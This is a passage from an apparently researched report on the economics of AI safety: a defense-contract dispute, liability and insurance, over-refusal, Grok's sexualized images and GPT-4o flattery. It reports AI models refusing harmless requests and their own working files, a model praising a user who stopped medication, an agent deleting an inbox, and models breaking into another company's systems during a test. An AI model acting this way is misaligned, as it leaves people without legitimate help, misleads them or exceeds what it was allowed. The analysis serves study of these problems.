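Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to target sabotage and deception, not contractors that openly enforce their terms. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If other labs reach the same conclusion, setting limits on military use becomes riskier for all of them.

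Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force.

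### What Anthropic expected to lose

The military itself had been a small customer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026) found that the Pentagon had paid Anthropic $2 million in 2025 under the agreement worth up to $200 million. At the time of the dispute, Anthropic's sales were running at $14 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, its spending would have been about 0.7% of Anthropic's annual sales.

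Anthropic expected the business to grow quickly, however. Its executives told the courts in March that the company would immediately lose more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Pentagon contracts, The Standard reported. They had forecast more than $500 million a year from the whole public sector in 2026, and said much or all of it could disappear if defense contractors cut ties with the company.

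The largest losses would have come from companies that wanted to avoid trouble with the government. One customer paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, citing the dispute. Two financial companies would not close deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at any time. The Standard puts the total value of disrupted negotiations with financial institutions at roughly $180 million. A partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the FDA, which eliminated more than $100 million of Anthropic's expected sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* also reports that a drug company asked to shorten its contract by 10 months. Some of these figures may overlap, so they cannot be added up.

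More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars."

Anthropic presented these numbers while asking for an emergency order, so it had a strong incentive to emphasize the worst case. The individual contracts are more convincing than the overall estimate because they are specific and at least one customer explicitly tied its decision to the dispute.

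The refusal also attracted customers. On February 28, the day after Trump's order, Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store. A Super Bowl advertisement had already raised its ranking earlier that month, so the dispute was not the only cause. Downloads bring in no money by themselves. Anthropic would need 625,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year to replace $150 million a year in lost Pentagon contracts, and 12.5 million to replace $3 billion.

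Most buyers who dislike a vendor's limits buy from someone else, and the vendor loses one contract. The US government could also drive away the vendor's other customers. The dispute therefore shows what a vendor can lose over a safety limit when the buyer has that power, but it is a poor guide to what a vendor would lose by refusing an ordinary company's request.

### Why rapid growth does not settle the question

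The forecast losses soon looked small compared with Anthropic's growth. Particle News reports that annualized revenue had risen from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time the company submitted a confidential draft prospectus. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the losses would have equaled about a fifth of February's annualized revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $3 billion every 16 days.

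But growth shows only that other customers added more revenue than the dispute took away. If annualized revenue would have reached $50 billion without the dispute, then the dispute was costing Anthropic $3 billion a year in revenue even as its total revenue more than tripled.

The worst case that Rao described also never fully happened. He had assumed that the government's actions would stand, and allowed that customers might read them broadly. Lin blocked many of those actions on March 26, less than a month after they began. The Justice Department also told her court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth's original announcement would have cut those contractors off from Anthropic entirely. The smaller losses under a partial ban therefore don't show that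 Rao's forecast for a full ban was wrong.

A shortage of computing capacity may also have hidden some of the damage. Particle News notes that demand was straining Anthropic's supply. When a company cannot serve everyone who wants its product, a customer who leaves frees capacity for another, and revenue barely changes. The loss appears later, when the company has enough capacity to have served both.

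Some of the lost business is unlikely to come back soon. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single AI provider. Even if Anthropic wins in court, it would have to compete for work it once had largely to itself.

Anthropic could estimate the cost better by using the same kind of comparison as for zero data retention, between customers that hold defense contracts and similar ones that do not. This would still miss customers without defense contracts who stayed away because they feared the government or came because they admired the refusal.

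In September, Anthropic still said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News. Nolan reports that the company's prospectus warns the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Such protections can be costly without reducing current revenue. For example, a bank that can cancel its three-year contract at any time pays the same this month as one that cannot, but Anthropic can count on much less money from that bank when deciding how much computing to reserve for later years.

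## Liability, indemnities and insurance

In the break-even condition, an accident matters to a company only to the extent that the company pays for it. Courts, contracts and insurers determine how much it pays. A careful company gains if it faces fewer claims, defeats more of them or pays lower insurance premiums than a careless one. So far, contracts have left most losses with deployers, and many insurers have sought the right to exclude AI from their policies.

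### How much care the law expects

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, expect US courts to judge negligence in AI cases by the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 in a case about a runaway barge. A company should take a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

Here *B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution only makes the harm less likely, *P* is the reduction in probability.

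Suppose an online pharmacy's chatbot answers questions about medicines. For $200,000 a year, the pharmacy could check every answer against official drug information, which would cut the yearly chance of a serious injury from 3% to 1%. If an injury would do $20 million of harm, the check prevents $400,000 of expected harm a year, twice its cost, so a pharmacy that skips it is negligent. If a second check at the same price cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent only $100,000 of expected harm a year, so skipping it would not be negligent.

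Without the first check, the pharmacy would expect to pay $600,000 a year in damages if every victim sued and won. With the check, it would owe no damages because it would have taken reasonable care. But many victims never sue, and others cannot prove that the chatbot caused their injury. If a quarter of the harm led to successful claims, the pharmacy's expected liability without the check would fall to $150,000 a year, and skipping the $200,000 check would be cheaper.

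Some laws do not require victims to prove negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI sold from December 9, 2026, makes producers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. But it may lead to few payments. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the original directive produced few successful claims, and quotes a law professor who thinks the new one keeps the original's main weaknesses.

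### From the user to the deployer to the provider

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made a deployer pay for a chatbot's false answer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, but Air Canada did not allow claims after the trip. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and that the correct rule was on another page of its website. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its site and awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees.

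A deployer that loses such a case may try to recover the money from its provider. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic and other providers offer comparable terms, and such contracts typically do not guarantee the model's performance. If a model's error misled travelers and cost an airline $3 million, and the airline had paid $150,000 in fees in the previous 12 months, it could recover at most 5% of its loss. It might recover nothing, because providers often also exclude liability for consequential damages (indirect losses such as lost business), as Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*.

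Even large companies have trouble negotiating better terms because they can choose from only a handful of frontier providers. CSIS reports that these companies often accept a division of liability they would refuse from any other kind of vendor. A provider with a riskier model may still bear the cost indirectly, by having to charge lower fees, if deployers can tell that its model is riskier.

A liability cap in a contract does not bind people who never signed it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a July 2026 security test, the two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a complete log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defenses. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.

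### What the indemnities cover

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, mainly over copyright. If a publisher sues a customer because a model reproduced part of a novel, the provider defends the customer and pays the damages. The exclusions CSIS lists include death and injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud and regulatory fines.

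The indemnities come with conditions. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Google could refuse to pay if the customer had switched off or ignored the filters the companies supplied. Microsoft asked customers who built products on its Azure OpenAI service to turn on filters for protected text and code, instruct the model not to infringe copyright, and test the product and keep the results. Anthropic's terms did not require filters, but excluded claims that arose from the customer's own prompts, from changes to the output or from knowing infringement.

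These terms reward copyright filtering much more than safety in general. Microsoft also required a jailbreak filter, which can prevent other harms, but customers who used it were still protected only against intellectual property claims. The online pharmacy would get no extra indemnity for checking its medical answers.

### What AI companies have paid

The largest settlement by an AI lab also concerned copyright. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for downloading their books from pirate libraries. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. A judge had ruled that training a model on books could be lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The Rio Times reported that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

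Buying the books would have been much cheaper for Anthropic than settling. At $30 a copy, they would have cost about $15 million, or 1% of the settlement, plus the cost of scanning them. Yet the settlement equals only about eight days of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It is also weak evidence about the value of making models safer, because the wrongdoing was in how Anthropic obtained the books, not in anything Claude did.

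Suits over suicide and self-harm concern safety more directly, but as of October 25, 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to the court records reviewed in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). In May 2025 a federal judge let a mother continue her case against Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company settled with families, and their cases ended in October 2026. That month, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt. It had also struggled to earn revenue, so the suits may not have been the main cause.

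OpenAI faces many more cases. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued the company in 2025. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June and eight more states followed on October 14.

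The eight states allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competing products lack. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

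OpenAI deploys ChatGPT itself, so there is no separate deployer to absorb these claims. The amounts could be large. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the states are using the same consumer protection approach that won $942 million from Meta. The threat may already have affected OpenAI's products. In August, while many private suits were pending, the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections.

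### How a premium could reward care

A lawsuit may come years after a company skips a precaution, if it comes at all, but insurance premiums are due every year. If insurers charge careful companies less, those companies save money on safety immediately.

Trout and colleagues propose a premium based on the average size of a claim, the chance of a claim each time someone uses the system, and the amount of use. Suppose an airline's chatbot has 10 million conversations a year, one in 500,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. The insurer expects 20 claims and $400,000 in losses. If a fifth of the premium goes to its expenses and profit, it charges $500,000. An airline that halves its chatbot's error rate could save $250,000 a year. The formula then adjusts the premium for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once.

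An insurer needs data on past losses to set such a price. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" in Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Known cases range from Moffatt's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, so it is hard to estimate a typical loss. Older claims are also of little use for predicting losses from newer models. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to test each system, both in normal use and under attack, and to base prices on the results.

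The insurer must also be able to see what precautions a company takes. If it cannot tell the careful airline from the careless one, it will charge both the average, $375,000. The careful airline then pays $125,000 too much and may drop its cover, which leaves the insurer with riskier customers, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. An airline that keeps its cover may also become less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes.

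An AI agent can cause an accident and leave poor records of it. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* (Li) describes an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why.

### One flaw, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from most customers cover the claims of a few in any year. Losses from AI models can be linked. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the market for business access to models. A flaw in one widely used model could cause losses at a bank, a hospital and an airline in the same week.

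Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will be between 80 and 120 in about 95% of years, and $130 million will cover the claims in almost any year. Now suppose all the losses come from one shared flaw, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but in the year the flaw appears, the insurer owes $10 billion.

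The insurer needs capital to cover claims that premiums do not, and investors want a return on that capital. The figures below are based on a 10% annual return, before the insurer's other expenses.

| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Capital needed beyond expected losses | $30 million | $9.9 billion |
| Cost of that capital per policy | $300 | $99,000 |
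| Premium | $10,300 | $109,000 |

AI risk lies between these extremes. Trout and colleagues point out that providers run several models with different weaknesses, that many developers keep a competitor's model as a backup, and that providers fix flaws quickly. No shared flaw has yet caused a major insured loss, but there have been near misses. In one, researchers found a vulnerability that could have leaked customers' data from any agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

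For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the provider's model. This protects the insurer but can leave the deployer with most of the loss, because the insurer refuses the claim and the provider pays no more than a year's fees. The provider then bears little of the loss, although it is the company best placed to fix the flaw.

### The exclusions of 2026

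Most companies' existing insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such "silent" cover. A company with silent cover pays the same premium however safe its AI system is.

Insurers are preparing to end this cover. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued three optional exclusions in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of them.

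| Form | Policy it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims. The forms define generative AI broadly, as a trained model that can create content such as text, images or code. Some insurers have written broader exclusions. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a W. R. Berkley exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. Under that wording, the insurer could refuse payment based on a plaintiff's unproven claim that AI was involved.

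More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, but not all of them use the exclusions yet, according to Phillips (2026) in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*. AIG, for example, has approval but says it has no current plans to use it. CSIS adds that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* also finds broad exclusions in policies that protect directors or cover employment claims, and considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now.

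A blanket exclusion for AI treats careful and careless companies alike. But it leaves each company responsible for its own losses, which gives a large bank a strong reason to invest in safety. A small company with few assets may stop using AI, or it may take the risk because it could not pay a large claim anyway.

### The new AI policies

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, mostly to deployers. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

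| Policy | What it covers | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output, regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | $50 million |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Performance below an agreed level | Not known |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Injury, property damage and advertising claims at small firms | Not known |
| Cowbell | Agents that exceed their authority, false output, data leaks, discrimination | Not known |

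HSB launched its AI liability policy in March 2026, according to AgentInsured's *AI Liability Insurance Market Map 2026*. Cowbell announced its own in November, with cover available from January 1, 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) says the policy pays for money an AI agent sends to the wrong people and the bill when an agent gets stuck in a loop, as well as claims by others.

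The frontier labs need far more cover than this. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while some of the claims against it run into billions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up their own insurance companies. That would help them set money aside, but they would still pay for their own losses.

### Whether safer systems pay lower premiums

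The most direct attempt to connect insurance with safety is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) published in 2025. AIUC also sells insurance, and its founder argues in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) that insurance gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk.

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 requires companies to show how well their systems perform. Outside testers check an agent every quarter, and it must reach set scores to keep its certificate. To limit hallucinations, for example, the standard calls for filters that check answers against the source material and citations that users can follow. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter to keep up with new attacks. The comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 comes from Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for AIUC, including the lead author.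 The standard has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so it rewards the maker of a customer service agent but not a frontier lab's safety research.

There is no public evidence yet that safer AI systems, or those with an AIUC-1 certificate, get lower premiums. Trout and colleagues recommend such discounts, using examples from other fields. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security. A 25% discount on the airline's $500,000 premium would save it $125,000 a year, enough to cover a $100,000 safety measure but not a $200,000 one.

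Being careful with AI may already help a company qualify for insurance. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask about a company's AI controls before they agree to insure it. AgentInsured says that an outside assessment also speeds up applications, though a faster application does not lower the premium.

Experience with cyber insurance suggests that discounts alone may not make companies much safer. CSIS cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and rarely enforced strict security requirements. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, citing a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. But companies that buy cyber insurance may have been more careful from the start.

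## When customers prefer less restricted or more agreeable models

Lawsuits and insurers give AI companies reasons to restrict their models, but many customers want fewer restrictions. Some are professionals whose ordinary questions chatbots misclassify as dangerous. Others want sexual images, or a chatbot that always agrees with them. A company can win users by giving them what they ask for, even when that harms them or others.

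### Why most refusals can be mistakes

A safety filter lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones, an error called over-refusal. Developers can make the filter stricter by having it block requests that are only mildly suspicious, but it then blocks more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter may block mostly harmless ones. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests the filter blocks, and *f* the share of harmless requests it blocks. Then

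$$\text{share of refusals that are mistakes} = \frac{(1-h)f}{(1-h)f + hd}$$

Suppose a chatbot receives 1 million requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful.

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (*d* = 95%, *f* = 1%) | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |
| Stricter (*d* = 99%, *f* = 3%) | 990 | 29,970 | 97% |
| More accurate (*d* = 95%, *f* = 0.05%) | 950 | 500 | 34% |

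Compared with the standard filter, the stricter one stops 40 more harmful requests a day but also blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the 40 requests are for help with a biological weapon, but not if they are for insults. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would be wrongly refused once every five days with the standard filter, about every other day with the stricter one, and once every 100 days with the more accurate one. The more accurate filter's 0.05% rate of mistaken refusals matches the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest weapons screening flagged.

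Mistaken refusals mostly affect people whose work involves requests that look harmful. A security tester needs attacks that work, an emergency doctor may ask how much of a drug is lethal, and a crime novelist may want a believable poisoning. These customers have good reason to pay for a model that helps them. A provider can check who they are and apply a looser filter, since few of their requests are harmful. Anthropic's looser terms for military users followed similar reasoning, although the Pentagon wanted even fewer limits.

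### How often models refuse harmless requests

In 2023, Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, an early test with 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. On that test, models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

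Some recent models still refuse many requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's flagship in April 2026, refused 92% of the benign prompts and all the borderline ones. The benign set had only 12 prompts, each run five times, so the 92% figure is weak evidence of how often the model refuses benign biology prompts in general. Across all the prompts, including riskier ones, Opus 4.7 refused 97%, while Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1%. Biologists would find those two models more useful, but people who intend harm might too.

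Over-refusal can also stop an AI agent from doing any work. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of agents' research skills, found that Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for someone else's malicious code and refused to edit them. To prevent this, the test's designers added a note to every agent's instructions. Anthropic has since released several newer models.

### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

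Refusals differ in how much they annoy people. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades responses on a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a refusal that scolds the user or ends the conversation. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to flat refusals. Among the responses that withheld something, they minded partial answers least.

Participants in the study also judged whether each response was ethically appropriate. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in their judgments, and the user's intent explained only 0.04%. A company therefore seems to earn little goodwill by refusing even harmful requests.

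Explaining refusals helps somewhat. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) tested a chatbot that sometimes said it could not answer, which is not quite the same as a safety refusal. When these refusals were rare, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Users who received explanations were still slightly less satisfied overall than users whose chatbot never refused.

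OpenAI has moved away from flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how it trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The training penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and rewards help, including indirect help. If a user asks about a lethal dose, such a model might describe the signs of an overdose and say when to call an ambulance, but leave out the quantity. Compared with OpenAI's earlier model o3, GPT-5 was more helpful, safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and less severe in its remaining failures. The two models also differed in other ways, but OpenAI saw the same pattern in controlled experiments. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the model to add an explanation and a safer alternative.

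### Demand for adult content and uncensored models

Many people want exactly what a model's restrictions forbid, and partial answers do not satisfy them. It is less clear how much they will pay. Character.AI's fictional companions attracted millions of users, but the company struggled to earn revenue from them.

OpenAI has hesitated to enter this market. In October 2025 Altman said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the company repeatedly postponed the plan, which depended on keeping minors out. By September 2026 the plan had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

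Users can also avoid a provider's restrictions by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They can modify such a model so that it rarely refuses requests. Its developer cannot screen what they do with it on their own computers and earns nothing directly from this use.

Some websites use AI to make fake nude images from photographs of real people. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that leading sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. At least two sites sent photos to a model they labeled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Visits are a poor guide to revenue, since six of the ten sites Mantzarlis tested produced a nude image for free.

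### Grok's image tools

Elon Musk's company xAI tried to attract users with a permissive chatbot, Grok, which is also available on his social network X. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) describes how xAI loosened its limits in 2025. Musk promoted a new measure of success, the number of seconds people spent talking to Grok. The company released a flirtatious companion, Ani, with instructions to act jealous and keep users talking. For most of the year, only two or three people worked on xAI's safety team, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that users might make sexual images of children or celebrities.

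In December xAI built its image editor into X, and users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors, that Grok refused illegal requests, and that the company fixed any failures immediately.

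Grok grew quickly during the scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same period of December. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) puts Grok's US market share at 17.8% in January, up from 14% in December. Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* estimates that the mobile app earned $17 million after app store fees in January, its best month.

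The image tools may not have caused much of this growth. Grok's share had already risen from 1.9% to 14% over the previous 11 months, about 1.1 points a month. Growth jumped to 3.8 points in January, but the scandal also gave Grok free publicity, and an analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason for its growth. Google's Gemini gained 12 points over the year, although the largest AI companies usually restrict such images strictly. Claude's app earned $2.69 per download, compared with Grok's $0.89. Grok's many downloads in India, which bring in little money, may explain part of that gap.

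X first limited image generation to paying accounts, a step critics described as charging for abuse. It then said it would block revealing images of real people in countries where such images were illegal. But Reuters found in February that the separate Grok chatbot still made them. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, xAI and X removed more of these images only after inquiries.

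Governments responded within weeks, but penalties have been slow. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3 (Branch, *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, 2026). In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the images had broken privacy law (The Canadian Press, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). The UK regulator Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but its investigation was still open in October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). An EU investigation was also unresolved in December (Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X had filed three annual risk reports with the EU without mentioning Grok as a risk.

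The scandal could still prove expensive for SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November, alleging that it deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to lure users. SpaceX warned investors that it might lose access to some countries, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026). The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reports that the company has set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses.

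The $500 million may also cover other cases, but if a sixth of it were for Grok, that share would exceed the $79 million the app earned in its first year of sales. However, the full sum is only 0.2% of xAI's $250 billion valuation when SpaceX bought it. Managers who believed that faster growth would add even 1% to that valuation might have considered the risk worth taking.

The EU responded with a new law, which Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links to the outrage over Grok. Since December 2, 2026, the law has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban also covers systems whose sellers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such material. Fines can reach €35 million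 or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

If regulators enforce the ban, no company can win EU customers by leaving these safeguards out. But on the ban's first day, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

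### GPT-4o and flattery

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, began in late April 2025, when an update made it too agreeable. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they said. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and that the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had also trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor flattering answers.

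Users know immediately whether an answer is pleasant, but they may never learn that its praise was undeserved. Honest advice is therefore often a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using it, and a short user test mostly measures whether people enjoyed the conversation.

Many users still valued GPT-4o for its warmth after OpenAI withdrew the update. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested until the company restored it for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026).

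Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o planned street protests at OpenAI's headquarters (PiunikaWeb, 2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes others who tried to recreate the model. Campaigners at GPT-4o Restoration sorted users' posts by their reasons for keeping the model and found that 36% described a trusted relationship.

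By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only subscribers could choose it. If one user in 20 had a subscription, about 2% of subscribers were using it. OpenAI could afford to lose them, but it tried to keep them. ITPro quotes the company as saying their feedback led to improvements in the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

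Warmth can also increase a company's legal risk. The parents of the 16-year-old who died by suicide blame GPT-4o's design in their lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Which restrictions competition weakens

Companies have the least reason to keep restrictions that mainly protect their image, such as bans on swearing or on erotica for adults, because users dislike them and removing them may harm nobody. However, ChatGPT's adult mode stalled because lifting the restriction for adults could also expose minors to erotica.

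Restrictions that protect users last longer if users soon notice the benefit. An accountant wants a model that points out mistakes, and will stop using one that approves an incorrect tax return. A lonely person may prefer a model that always agrees, and any harm may take months to appear. Competition for consumers' attention therefore weakens protection against flattery and dependence more than protection against obvious errors.

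Companies are most likely to weaken restrictions that protect other people when many customers want to cause the harm, as many Grok users did. The women in the photographs were not acting as customers, so they could not penalize xAI by switching to another chatbot. Only courts, regulators, advertisers or app stores could penalize the company.

Hardly any customers want to build a biological weapon, so a lab loses almost no sales by refusing to help with one. It loses sales mainly when its filter mistakenly blocks harmless questions from biologists. Competition then pushes the lab to loosen the filter for everyone, unless it can make the filter more accurate.

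## Safety as a brand for frontier AI companies

Customers who cannot check a lab's safety work may rely on its reputation instead. Anthropic has built its public image around safety, and it hopes to influence other labs as well as increase sales. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that a lab known for safety can push its competitors to become safer too, which he calls the "race to the top".

### How the race to the top is meant to work

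A reputation for safety should attract cautious customers and researchers to an AI lab. Their money and talent keep the lab at the frontier, where competitors pay attention to what it does. Competitors then copy its safety practices to avoid losing customers and recruits to it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no example of such a practice, so outsiders cannot check his account.

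He also admits that the strategy conflicts with itself, because leading gives a lab more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

### Whether researchers come and stay

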